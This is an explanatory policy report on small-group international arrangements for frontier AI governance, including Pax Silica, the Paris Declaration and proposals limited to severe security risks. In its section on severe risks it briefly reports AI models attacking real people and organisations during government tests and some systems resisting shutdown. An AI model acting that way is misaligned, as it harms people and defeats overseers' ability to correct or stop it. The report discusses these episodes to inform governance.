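# Minilateral arrangements for frontier AI safety, and whether their scope should widen beyond security

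## What a minilateral arrangement is and how one is designed

A minilateral arrangement is a small, selected group of states that cooperate for a defined purpose, usually without a treaty or a large secretariat. One example is the Group of Seven (G7), in which seven rich democracies coordinate policy. Since 2023 several such groups have taken up frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether these groups should cover only the gravest security risks or also technical standards, health or economic questions.

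Scholars also disagree about how many members a minilateral group can have. Koga (2022), in *A New Strategic Minilateralism in the Indo-Pacific*, sets the range at three to five states and includes both formal and informal groups. He cites a definition by Bhubhindar Singh and Sarah Teo that allows up to nine and puts more weight on informality and exclusivity. Koga concedes that the number is relative to what else exists in a region, since the Southeast Asian association ASEAN counted as multilateral when it had only five members. Size is therefore a weak test of whether a group is minilateral, but the founders of these groups all choose members to suit a purpose. According to the World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* (2026), the groups also put shared interests ahead of shared values, which leaves room for states that distrust each other.

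Unlike an alliance, a minilateral group usually involves no promise by its members to defend one another, even when it works on military matters. Koga judged in 2022 that the members of the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the US) and of AUKUS (Australia, the UK and the US) did not yet share the strategic interests that a firmer military alignment would need.

A treaty organisation, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), can make legally binding rules for its members and monitor whether they comply. Informal bodies cannot, as *Hybrid institutional complexes in global governance* explains, but they are easier to set up and reshape. They can still agree on common standards, share information and build trust.

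A universal body is open to every state. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, was the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). *Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats* describes equal treatment of all parties as one mark of multilateral relations. A minilateral group does not treat all states equally, because it separates members from outsiders. Semul (2026), in *From Multilateralism to Minilateralism*, rates multilateral bodies high on legitimacy and low on efficiency, and thinks a small group's legitimacy depends on its design.

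### The argument for small groups, and the early objections

The political economist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, though the practice is older. The G7 goes back to a summit at Rambouillet in 1975, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, dates from 1989. The journalist Moisés Naím brought the idea to a wider public in *Minilateralism* (2009).

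When Naím wrote, the last global trade deal dated from 1994 and the last significant agreement on nuclear non-proliferation from 1995. Since then, talks had kept failing while the need for cooperation grew. He proposed inviting "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact" on a problem. He called this the magic number, which varies by problem. He put it at about 20 for trade, because the G20 economies make up 85% of the world economy, and about 20 for climate, because the top 20 polluters account for 75% of greenhouse gas emissions. For nuclear proliferation, he put it at 21.

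For trade and climate, the method amounts to ranking states by their share of the problem and including them in order until their combined share is large enough. How much is enough is a judgement call. A restatement of the argument published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) reduced the climate group to the 10 largest polluters.

Naím expected countries that weren't invited to call minilateral deals undemocratic. He answered that the deals should stay open to any country willing to follow the founders' rules. This lets latecomers join but gives them no say over the existing rules.

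Stewart Patrick's *The New "New Multilateralism"* (2015) was an influential early critique. Patrick, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, accepted that small groups are fast, that they let governments take on one manageable piece of a problem at a time, and that they let geopolitical rivals cooperate in one forum while they quarrel in others. But he doubted that they got better results. The Major Economies Forum brought together the 17 largest emitters of greenhouse gases, which is close to Naím's magic number for climate. Patrick called its achievements negligible because it mostly released summaries written by the chair. The most promising climate agreement of the time was a bilateral one between the US and China. Having fewer parties makes talks easier, but it doesn't resolve real conflicts of interest.

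Patrick also worried about forum-shopping, in which a state takes an issue to whichever body is most likely to give it the result it wants. The US had long assumed that forum-shopping would work in its favor. Then China launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015, and Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined it despite American objections. If every power builds its own forums, the world could split into competing blocs.

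His remaining objections concern fairness. The G20 makes decisions that affect the many countries without a seat, and it has no robust way to check whether its members keep their pledges. Small groups may also replace public goods with club goods. A club good is a benefit that members share and can withhold from outsiders, such as early warning of a software flaw that goes only to member governments. A public good, such as the absence of a pandemic, reaches everyone.

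Patrick did not want to abolish small groups. FATF's standards later appeared in UN Security Council resolutions, so a small group can contribute to a formal institution as well as weaken it. In *The Middle Power Moment* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he expects middle powers (influential states other than the US and China) to work through both standing institutions and purpose-built coalitions.

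The same trade-off arises in health treaties. *Exploring Models for an International Legal Agreement on the Global Antimicrobial Commons* finds that a small founding group can commit to more ambitious goals because it has less need to weaken them to reach consensus. But a closed group could not govern drug resistance fairly or effectively for the whole world. This kind of ambition is usually called depth, meaning how far a group's commitments require members to do what they would not otherwise do. For example, a joint statement of concern about AI is shallow, while a duty to hand unreleased models to another member's testers would be deep.

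### What founders decide

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) sets out political scientists' standard list of five choices in designing an institution. It starts from the premise that states build institutions to further their own goals, so differences in design are deliberate.

| Choice | Question for the founders | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who belongs, and can others join? | The G7 takes only rich countries; the UN is inclusive by design |
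| Scope | Which issues does the group cover? | A 1965 US–Canada deal covered the car trade; the Antarctic Treaty System covers science, economics and politics |
| Centralisation | Does one body do some of the work for everyone? | The International Monetary Fund collects and publishes members' payments data |
| Control | How does the group decide? | States have equal votes in the UN General Assembly; five can veto in the Security Council |
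| Flexibility | How do the rules change? | Many commodity agreements expire after five to seven years unless members renegotiate them |

A secretariat makes an arrangement more centralised, but it need not have any power to punish. Under the WTO's predecessor, for example, a panel ruled on trade disputes but left retaliation to the injured state. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 still rely on an ad hoc secretariat and on agendas that each host sets. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that this limits the summits' long-term effect on policy. The choice of whether to have a secretariat also affects who controls the arrangement, because whoever writes the agenda has much of the power in an informal group that rarely votes.

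An arrangement's scope affects bargaining as well as workload, because covering more issues can allow issue linkage, in which parties join two or more issues in one bargain so that a gain on one makes up for a loss on another. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

The best design depends on what makes cooperation hard. Koremenos and colleagues separate distribution problems, in which states prefer different versions of a deal, from enforcement problems, in which they have reasons to cheat on it. Frontier AI has both. Agreeing on a common test for dangerous capabilities is largely a distribution problem, because most states would gain from a single method but each may want its own to be chosen. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is an enforcement problem, because a member that breaks it could gain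 a lead over the others. A light, informal group can probably handle the common test, but the promise would need some way to check that members are keeping it.

Founding choices are also hard to undo. Germany and Japan still have no permanent seat on the UN Security Council because its permanent members were chosen in 1944–45.

### Growing by states or by issues

A group can add states and issues independently. NATO took in Eastern European members while remaining a defence alliance. The China–Japan–Korea summit kept the same three members but widened its agenda. It began as an informal meeting on the edge of ASEAN gatherings, and Koga describes how it gained a secretariat in 2010 and gradually took on economic and diplomatic topics.

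The AI summits have added both countries and topics. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes how membership has swollen since 2023 and how safety and security, once the defining topics, now compete with promises to spread AI faster. It predicted that the crowding would keep the main track of the 2026 Delhi summit from advancing governance in any tangible way, and suggested that smaller expert or regional meetings were more promising. That worry is reasonable, but because both kinds of growth happened together, we can't tell from the summits which one did the damage.

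There are half-steps between staying put and growing:

- **Guests and observers** attend without becoming members. France brought Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea into the G7's discussions in 2026, as Brookings records.
- **"Plus" formats** let members work with outsiders on particular projects. China, Japan and South Korea devised a "trilateral+X" formula for this in 2019, and the Quad invited Vietnam, South Korea and New Zealand to talks on Covid-19.
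- **Working groups** let officials take up a new topic without making it the main business of the whole group.

Founders can also set conditions for new members. When the US and a handful of partners launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction, they let other countries join if they endorsed the founders' norms. Patrick notes that such conditions make the original mandate more likely to survive as membership grows.

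### Frontier AI and its severe risks

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The frontier moves as developers release better models, so regulators need a way to mark it. Several use the amount of computation used in training. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's site, finds that South Korean and Chinese frameworks are converging on a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. South Korea also considers a system's capabilities and its impact on society.

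The debate about small groups is mostly about the severe risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. The evidence is strongest for cyberattack. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest test. The test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had taken five months to design and build. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help.

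The institute ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and no human defenders on watch. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). The institute regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do. AI-assisted attacks have already hit real targets, including the Canadian government and the European Commission.

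The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that it is hard to judge how much material obstacles still hold people back. In more recent tests by the AI Security Institute, models got better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

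Loss of control is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence up to late 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for it, but later reports are less reassuring. In August, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked real people and organisations during tests by the AI Security Institute. According to the news outlet Rudaw, a UN panel of 40 scientists and experts found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

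Behaviour of this kind could lead to a full loss of control, though these episodes did not amount to one. In a letter to the prime minister on 30 November, the AI Security Institute's leaders wrote that they had no reliable evidence that present safeguards would keep more powerful systems under control. According to Inc. Russia (2026), they also admitted that they did not know when or by how much AI development would speed up.

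### Two meanings of "security"

People who want a small group to stick to "security" can mean two different things. One is safety from AI, which means protection against harm that AI systems cause or enable, including misuse and loss of control. The other is technology security, which means protecting chips, models and supply chains from theft, diversion or coercion by rivals.

Rivals may share an interest in safety from AI. The US and China compete over chips and supply chains, but GCSP finds that governments on both sides worry about much the same dangers, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI helping terrorists obtain a pathogen. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Most of the evidence for this convergence, though, consists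 of separate national laws and frameworks, which don't show that the two governments trust each other enough to act together.

A group that works on technology security has to exclude rivals, because the work is directed against them. Britain's position shows how one government can pursue both security against a rival and cooperation with it on safety. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, argued that Britain should cooperate with China on safety tests, incident reports and crisis hotlines, while granting that China is a security worry for Britain (IBTimes UK, *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns*, 2026). Her reason for looking beyond allies was that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere" (Associated Press, *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead*,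 2026).

The two aims overlap in places. If a rival or criminal group steals a frontier model, technology security has failed and a dangerous tool is in new hands, perhaps without its safeguards. The aims can also conflict, because joint safety testing may reveal things about a model that its home government would rather keep secret. A group that takes on both aims will therefore find it hard to admit a rival to the safety work without exposing its work on technology security.

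## The small groups now working on frontier AI

By December 2026, governments had formed several overlapping groups on advanced AI and signed several overlapping texts. None of the texts in the table is a treaty.

| Group or text | Members or signatories | Core purpose | Issues covered | Binding? | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica (December 2025) | 26 signatories, including the EU, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US | Secure the supply chain for AI | Minerals, energy, chips, networks, software, frontier models | No | US leads; China outside |
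| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership (June 2026) | 35 signatories | Favour growth over strict regulation | Regulation, private investment, cooperation on AI | No | US in; China outside |
| San Francisco Declaration (15 November 2026) | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the UK, the US | Protect the technologies and infrastructure that AI depends on | Theft and illicit transfer, ports, energy, communications | No | US in; China outside |
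| G7 "trusted partners" scheme (June 2026) | Countries or companies, not named | Give users outside the US access to advanced US models | Model access, cyber defence | No, but the US order that prompted it was | US would grant access; China outside |
| Paris Declaration (9 November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies | Make frontier AI safe enough to adopt | Evaluation, accountability, incident reporting | No | Neither |
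| The Network (2024) | Founded by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Improve the science of testing AI | Measurement and evaluation | No | US in; China outside |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Cited in the Paris Declaration, which does not list its backers | Control of frontier models | Frontier models | No | Not stated in the Paris Declaration |
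| US–China dialogue | The US and China | Manage shared AI risks | Incident warnings, testing methods, misuse | No | Both |
| G7 proposal for a standards body | A G7 initiative | Common standards | Technical standards | No, a proposal | US in the G7; China outside |

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. The Straits Times' *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* lists the first partners as Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* also counts Britain as a founder, which fits the official figure of seven original signatories. They were all worried about China, which mines around 70% of key rare earths. The State Department spoke of "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to apply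 pressure. According to VOA, it also said the group was not meant to isolate any one country.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed the group. According to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, he told the Financial Times that the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to building networks for AI innovation and that no group existed to manage the AI economy. He also hoped the group would help shape an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact. He thinks the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" can lead states to pay for duplicate, inefficient technology.

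This resembles Naím's case for small groups, but with a different selection rule. Naím would invite the states with the largest share of a problem, starting with China for rare earths, whereas Pax Silica invites suppliers that the US trusts.

The founding declaration only encourages signatories to work together on a long list of "strategic pillars". ABC Color's *Gobierno firma con EE.UU. ceder energía y tierras raras para centros IA* (2026) quotes the passage that lists frontier foundation models between software platforms and network infrastructure, as another part of the supply chain.

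Pax Silica's membership grew quickly in 2026. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). India signed on 20 February, during the Delhi AI summit (Hindustan Times, *US Under Secretary Helberg to visit India to advance Pax Silica*). Ten more joined around a summit in Washington in June: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama (Mint). Paraguay became the 26th signatory on 23 October, though other counts differ slightly. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

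At the launch, the State Department wanted to unite the countries that host the most advanced technology companies. Paraguay later joined because of its critical minerals and hydroelectric power. The idea of a useful member had changed, but the group's purpose stayed the same, since a supply-chain group needs ore and electricity as much as it needs chipmakers.

Joining Pax Silica requires little of a country. When Paraguay signed, the US announcement named no projects, deadlines, investments or companies, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos incorporó a Paraguay a la declaración Pax Silica* (2026). The Dutch case is stronger evidence. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines for producing advanced chips. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister signed in the same week that his government was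 lobbying Washington against a bill that would have let the US block some of ASML's sales to China. If membership had required a common export policy, the Dutch would probably have stayed out.

Helberg takes a more favorable view of the mixed membership, telling Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar, which are deeply hostile to each other, had signed the same document because shared supply chains mattered more to them than shared ideologies. That may be part of the reason, but countries can also easily sign a document alongside an enemy when it requires very little of them.

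Bean reports that critics find Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the US, and object to the absence of Canada and Mexico. He still rates it as the best placed group of its kind. infoLibre describes the EU's signature as a step into vassalage. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites better coordination among trusted partners and new opportunities for European business.

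### The June statement and the San Francisco Declaration

The June summit also produced the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Its 35 signatories outnumbered Pax Silica's members, so signing it did not make a state a member. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The signatories also promised to mobilise the private sector and cooperate broadly on AI, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). Helberg, quoted by The National, summarised the statement by saying that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction".

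The 35 signatories had endorsed a general statement in favour of growth. By August, however, the State Department had prepared a letter telling all of them that they must choose between the US-led coalition and Beijing's competing framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the assurance in December that the initiative was not meant to isolate anyone.

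Ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, at a "founders retreat" that Helberg convened. Reports that mention nine are leaving out the US. The signatories were the seven original members of Pax Silica plus Qatar, the UAE and India, so none of the states that joined Pax Silica in or after June signed. According to Mint, the Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. But Daily Tribune's *Philippines holds final say on Clark AI hub as talks continue* (2026) reports that on 1 December Helberg was still describing the declaration as the work of the US and nine partners, so the four had probably not signed by then.

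Pax Silica therefore grew wide first, and then a core of early members tried to go further. The declaration itself, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mostly defines what the signatories want to protect:

- **Sensitive technologies** are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. They count as sensitive if their theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. They also count if their unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the signatories' security.
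- **Critical infrastructure** covers the ports, transport, communications and energy systems behind those supply chains, along with the digital platforms that coordinate them.

The text calls protecting both a "shared endeavor" but does not say what one signatory must do when another loses a technology to theft. A footnote explains that "super intelligence", a term used throughout, means artificial intelligence to some participants, so it should not be read as a claim about machines that surpass people.

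According to Mint, the signatories also agreed to draw up a joint list of technologies and supply chains that need more protection. This could be the most demanding part of the project, because each state would have to accept that some of its own exports are sensitive. The Dutch quarrel over ASML suggests how hard that would be. This is what Koremenos and colleagues call a distribution problem, since every state may want a list but prefer that it affect other countries' companies.

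The declaration resolves to set up working groups without naming them. The State Department's accompanying note proposes five:

1. policy frameworks that favour innovation
2. adoption of AI in key sectors
3. cooperation across the AI supply chain
4. "safe harbors" and hubs for supply-chain security
5. AI security and resilience

The first two have little to do with security in either sense. The fifth is the most likely place for work on safety from AI, but the note names it without giving it a mandate. It could end up guarding models against theft or helping members protect power grids from AI-assisted attacks. Helberg's remarks in June allow for the second reading, since he said he saw the dangers of AI in terms of threats to critical infrastructure and cyber security. The word "misuse" in the definition of sensitive technologies also allows for it. Neither the declaration nor the note mentions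 model evaluations, incident reports or loss of control.

China objected to the new text. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines, VOA reports. She spoke a few days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen, and added that the two governments remained in touch about the meeting.

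It is too early to judge Pax Silica by its results, but so far it has announced much more than it has finished. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or officials had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a platform to check cargo and speed trusted shipments through customs, beginning in Panama. The public funding notice listed the programme's total as $0, and by mid-November Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm a winner.

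In the Philippines, the US wants to help build a 1,620-hectare industrial hub at New Clark City. About 30 companies have expressed interest, according to the Daily Tribune, but on 1 December Helberg named no tenants and gave no timetable. Projects of this size often take years, so a slow first year does not prove much, but the new working groups will start with little institutional support.

### The G7's "trusted partners"

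Pax Silica deals mostly with the inputs to AI. After the US government cut off foreigners' access to two finished models, the G7 had to consider who may use such models.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. These controls govern the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The National reports that Anthropic had to cut off all foreigners, including those living in the US, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the department feared that the wrong people could compromise and obtain the models. The company had previously said it tuned them to reduce misuse.

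The order applied to allies and rivals alike, so a hospital in Canada would have lost access on the same terms as a laboratory in China. Three days later, the G7 leaders met at Evian in France and discussed a way around this problem. A "trusted partners" scheme would give countries or companies outside the US access to advanced American models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. They would use the models to strengthen cyber defences against rivals such as China.

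The case for sharing is that the same skill serves attack and defence. Anthropic developed Mythos to find flaws in code so that defenders could fix them, but attackers could use it to find the same flaws. An ally without access would have to defend itself with weaker tools. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the leaders that European access served both sides because their financial systems are interconnected. A successful attack on a European bank could reach American ones.

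Access of this kind is a clear example of a club good, but the club's members would be unusually unequal. In most small groups, each member contributes something it can withhold. Here the US would control nearly all of the benefit and could withdraw it by order, as it had just done. Whether the partners are countries or companies also matters, because if Washington approved companies one by one, a bank could qualify while its government had no say in the terms.

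The leaders did not settle any of this at Evian, and the scheme on access remained under discussion. In their joint statement, they promised closer coordination and assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. This moved the summit's formal output towards economics.

The immediate pressure soon eased because access to the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). It is unclear whether officials have taken the trusted partners idea any further. The Paris Declaration, signed in November, cites the Evian meeting as part of its groundwork but does not mention the scheme or promise anyone access to a model.

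Even with the scheme, allies still have no published rule that tells them when they might lose a model again. A June executive order set up a framework under which developers can voluntarily give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare argues that this framework, together with the action against Anthropic and a request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, amounts to a licensing system in practice. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose how the framework works. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that von der Leyen complained in December that both the US and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year.

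The two American initiatives were also in some tension. When Helberg told the Pax Silica summit on 25 June that governments should view AI as an opportunity, the order against Anthropic was still in force. A State Department representative told The National that technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". That may be true for the US, which keeps access either way, but to a partner that has lost access to a model, the two look much more like alternatives.

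### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 covers how the models themselves behave. Nine governments signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. So did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Government of the Netherlands published the full text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

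Having companies as signatories is unusual for a minilateral text. It brings in the people who can change how a model is built, tested or shut down, but it also limits the promises to what those companies were willing to accept.

The signatories commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards and methods. The framework would focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy, including loss of control. The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. The text mentions the Network as one body that could help make results comparable.

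This part of the declaration is the easiest to check. In a year, anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and whether its results can be compared. But the word "non-sensitive" creates a large exception. Other testers would most want details of how a model helped with a pathogen or broke into a network, which are also the details a government would most want to withhold.

The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards throughout a model's life, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

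Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to have ways to shut down a model within their control, even during training or internal use. As written, this is a strong promise, since much of what worries the AI Security Institute and others could happen before a model reaches the public. But developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds a second qualifier, "as appropriate". They merely acknowledge the risk that safeguards could be removed from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

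**Incident reporting.** The signatories commit to sharing information and to early warning systems. They see value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing timely news of serious cyber incidents and failures of control among companies, among governments and between the two. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers who have reasonable grounds to raise concerns about systemic risks.

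The language is weakest where a new institution would be needed. On reporting, the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". They have not agreed that one should exist and have deliberately left its scope open.

The declaration has no deadlines, budget or secretariat, and no penalties for signatories that break their commitments. It also leaves undecided which models count as frontier models and how serious an incident must be to require reporting. The safety standards are those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so two governments could recognise quite different standards and both comply.

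That last point matters most for the American companies. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but the US government, their main regulator, did not. French or Japanese authorities can set conditions for models offered in their own markets, but they have much less power over what a company does with an unreleased model in California. The declaration does not specify whose rules apply there.

China, its developers, Google and Meta are also missing from the list of signatories. Only four of the G7 countries signed; Germany, Italy and the US did not. Some of the governments that signed have made promises elsewhere that are in tension with this one. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that Bahrain signed the June statement on AI opportunity, so it has backed both lighter regulation and strict compliance with safety standards. Bahrain can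 keep both promises if the standards are few and aimed at severe risks, but more standards would make that harder.

A shared format and a repository can give governments and companies most of what they need to compare test results. The promise to be able to shut down a dangerous model is weaker, because the declaration assigns nobody to check that developers keep it.

### Safety from AI, technology security or both

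The Paris Declaration, the Network and the US–China dialogue deal with safety from AI. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models seems to as well, judging by its title and its place in the Paris text. The proposed G7 standards body would too, if its standards are mainly for testing models.

Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration deal with technology security. The proposed working group on AI security and resilience could add some safety work, most likely on cyberattacks, but within a group that exists partly to reduce reliance on China. The June statement on AI opportunity is mainly about growth and regulation, and doesn't deal with security or safety.

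The trusted partners scheme has two aims. It controls who may use a powerful model, which is a matter of technology security, and it gives partners access to help them withstand attacks that such models make easier. Japan and the UK are pursuing both aims through separate texts, which they signed in Paris and San Francisco within six days.

No group that works on technology security includes China. The US and China do discuss safety in their own dialogue, but in mid-November VOA reported that their emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents was not yet operational.

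## The case for a body limited to severe security risks

Apart from their own dialogue, the US and China do not sit together in any of the small groups working on frontier AI. Supporters of a narrow body think a short agenda could change that, because a rival could join without putting its trade policy, subsidies or censorship rules up for negotiation. If the group dealt only with AI-enabled attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, its members would have little to discuss and could agree quickly. A small staff of specialists could do the work, and members could share sensitive findings because few people would need to see them. Success would be easy to judge by checking whether members reported serious incidents on time.

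In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a body of roughly this kind. Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that their open letter gave it two jobs, setting containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keeping a registry of serious security incidents. The scientists also wanted developers to isolate frontier models from outside networks at first. Six large technology companies had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House a month earlier, but the scientists thought voluntary commitments were not enough.

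Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures and sees no existential threat in them. A registry would be useful even if he is right, because engineers learn from recorded failures.

### From a list of dangers to a reporting deadline

The most detailed version of the argument is the July 2026 article on GCSP's site, which first ran on the Forbes website and which the centre published without endorsing its views. The article defends the proposal in Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report from a think tank in Mumbai that calls for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. It starts from rules that governments and developers have already adopted separately, and combines them into four parts:

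1. **A list of the worst risks.** These are cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of control.
2. **A threshold.** The rules would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations whose demonstrated capabilities go well beyond the previous state of the art.
3. **Tests before release.** Someone would check each of these models for the listed dangers before the public could use it.
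4. **Incident reports.** Developers would report critical incidents within about 72 hours.

Manipulation fits badly on the list because American and Chinese officials could both condemn it while meaning very different things. Chinese rules, for example, restrict chatbots from producing content related to the "subversion of state power", according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), which summarises the think tank's report, says the compact's minimum safeguards are meant to prevent only two "ultimate dangers": AI that enables weapons of mass destruction, and irreversible loss of control. Rivals would probably find this shorter list easier to accept.

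The case for a compute threshold is that regulators can know how much computation a model will use before a company trains it, but often learn what the model can do only afterwards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds that such a threshold concentrates the work on the world's 5 to 10 biggest companies. Belfield concedes that the approach would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made huge data centres less necessary.

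The article proposes reviewing the threshold as algorithms improve. But its second condition, that a model go well beyond the state of the art, would still exempt a model that only catches up with last year's leader, even if it were just as dangerous. This matters most for open-weight models, which tend to follow the leaders. A test for a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen, would close this gap.

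The article's evidence on testing before release comes from law, voluntary schemes and individual developers' policies. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the most capable general-purpose models. Shanghai AI Lab, working with the organisation Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release. The Emirati company G42 increases its scrutiny as a model's capabilities cross set thresholds. None of these measures obliges a government to accept another country's test results, so an international body would have to add that requirement.

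The evidence on incident reports is firmer and has grown since July. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report. In October the Trump administration's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*.

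A common definition would still need work. The article's list of critical incidents includes stolen weights and autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, but also "behaviors outside intended limits", which could describe almost any software fault. A report at the three-day deadline would help other developers fix the same weakness, but it would do little to stop an attack in progress, given that GPT-6.2 Astra needed only about five hours to get through the UK's simulated company network.

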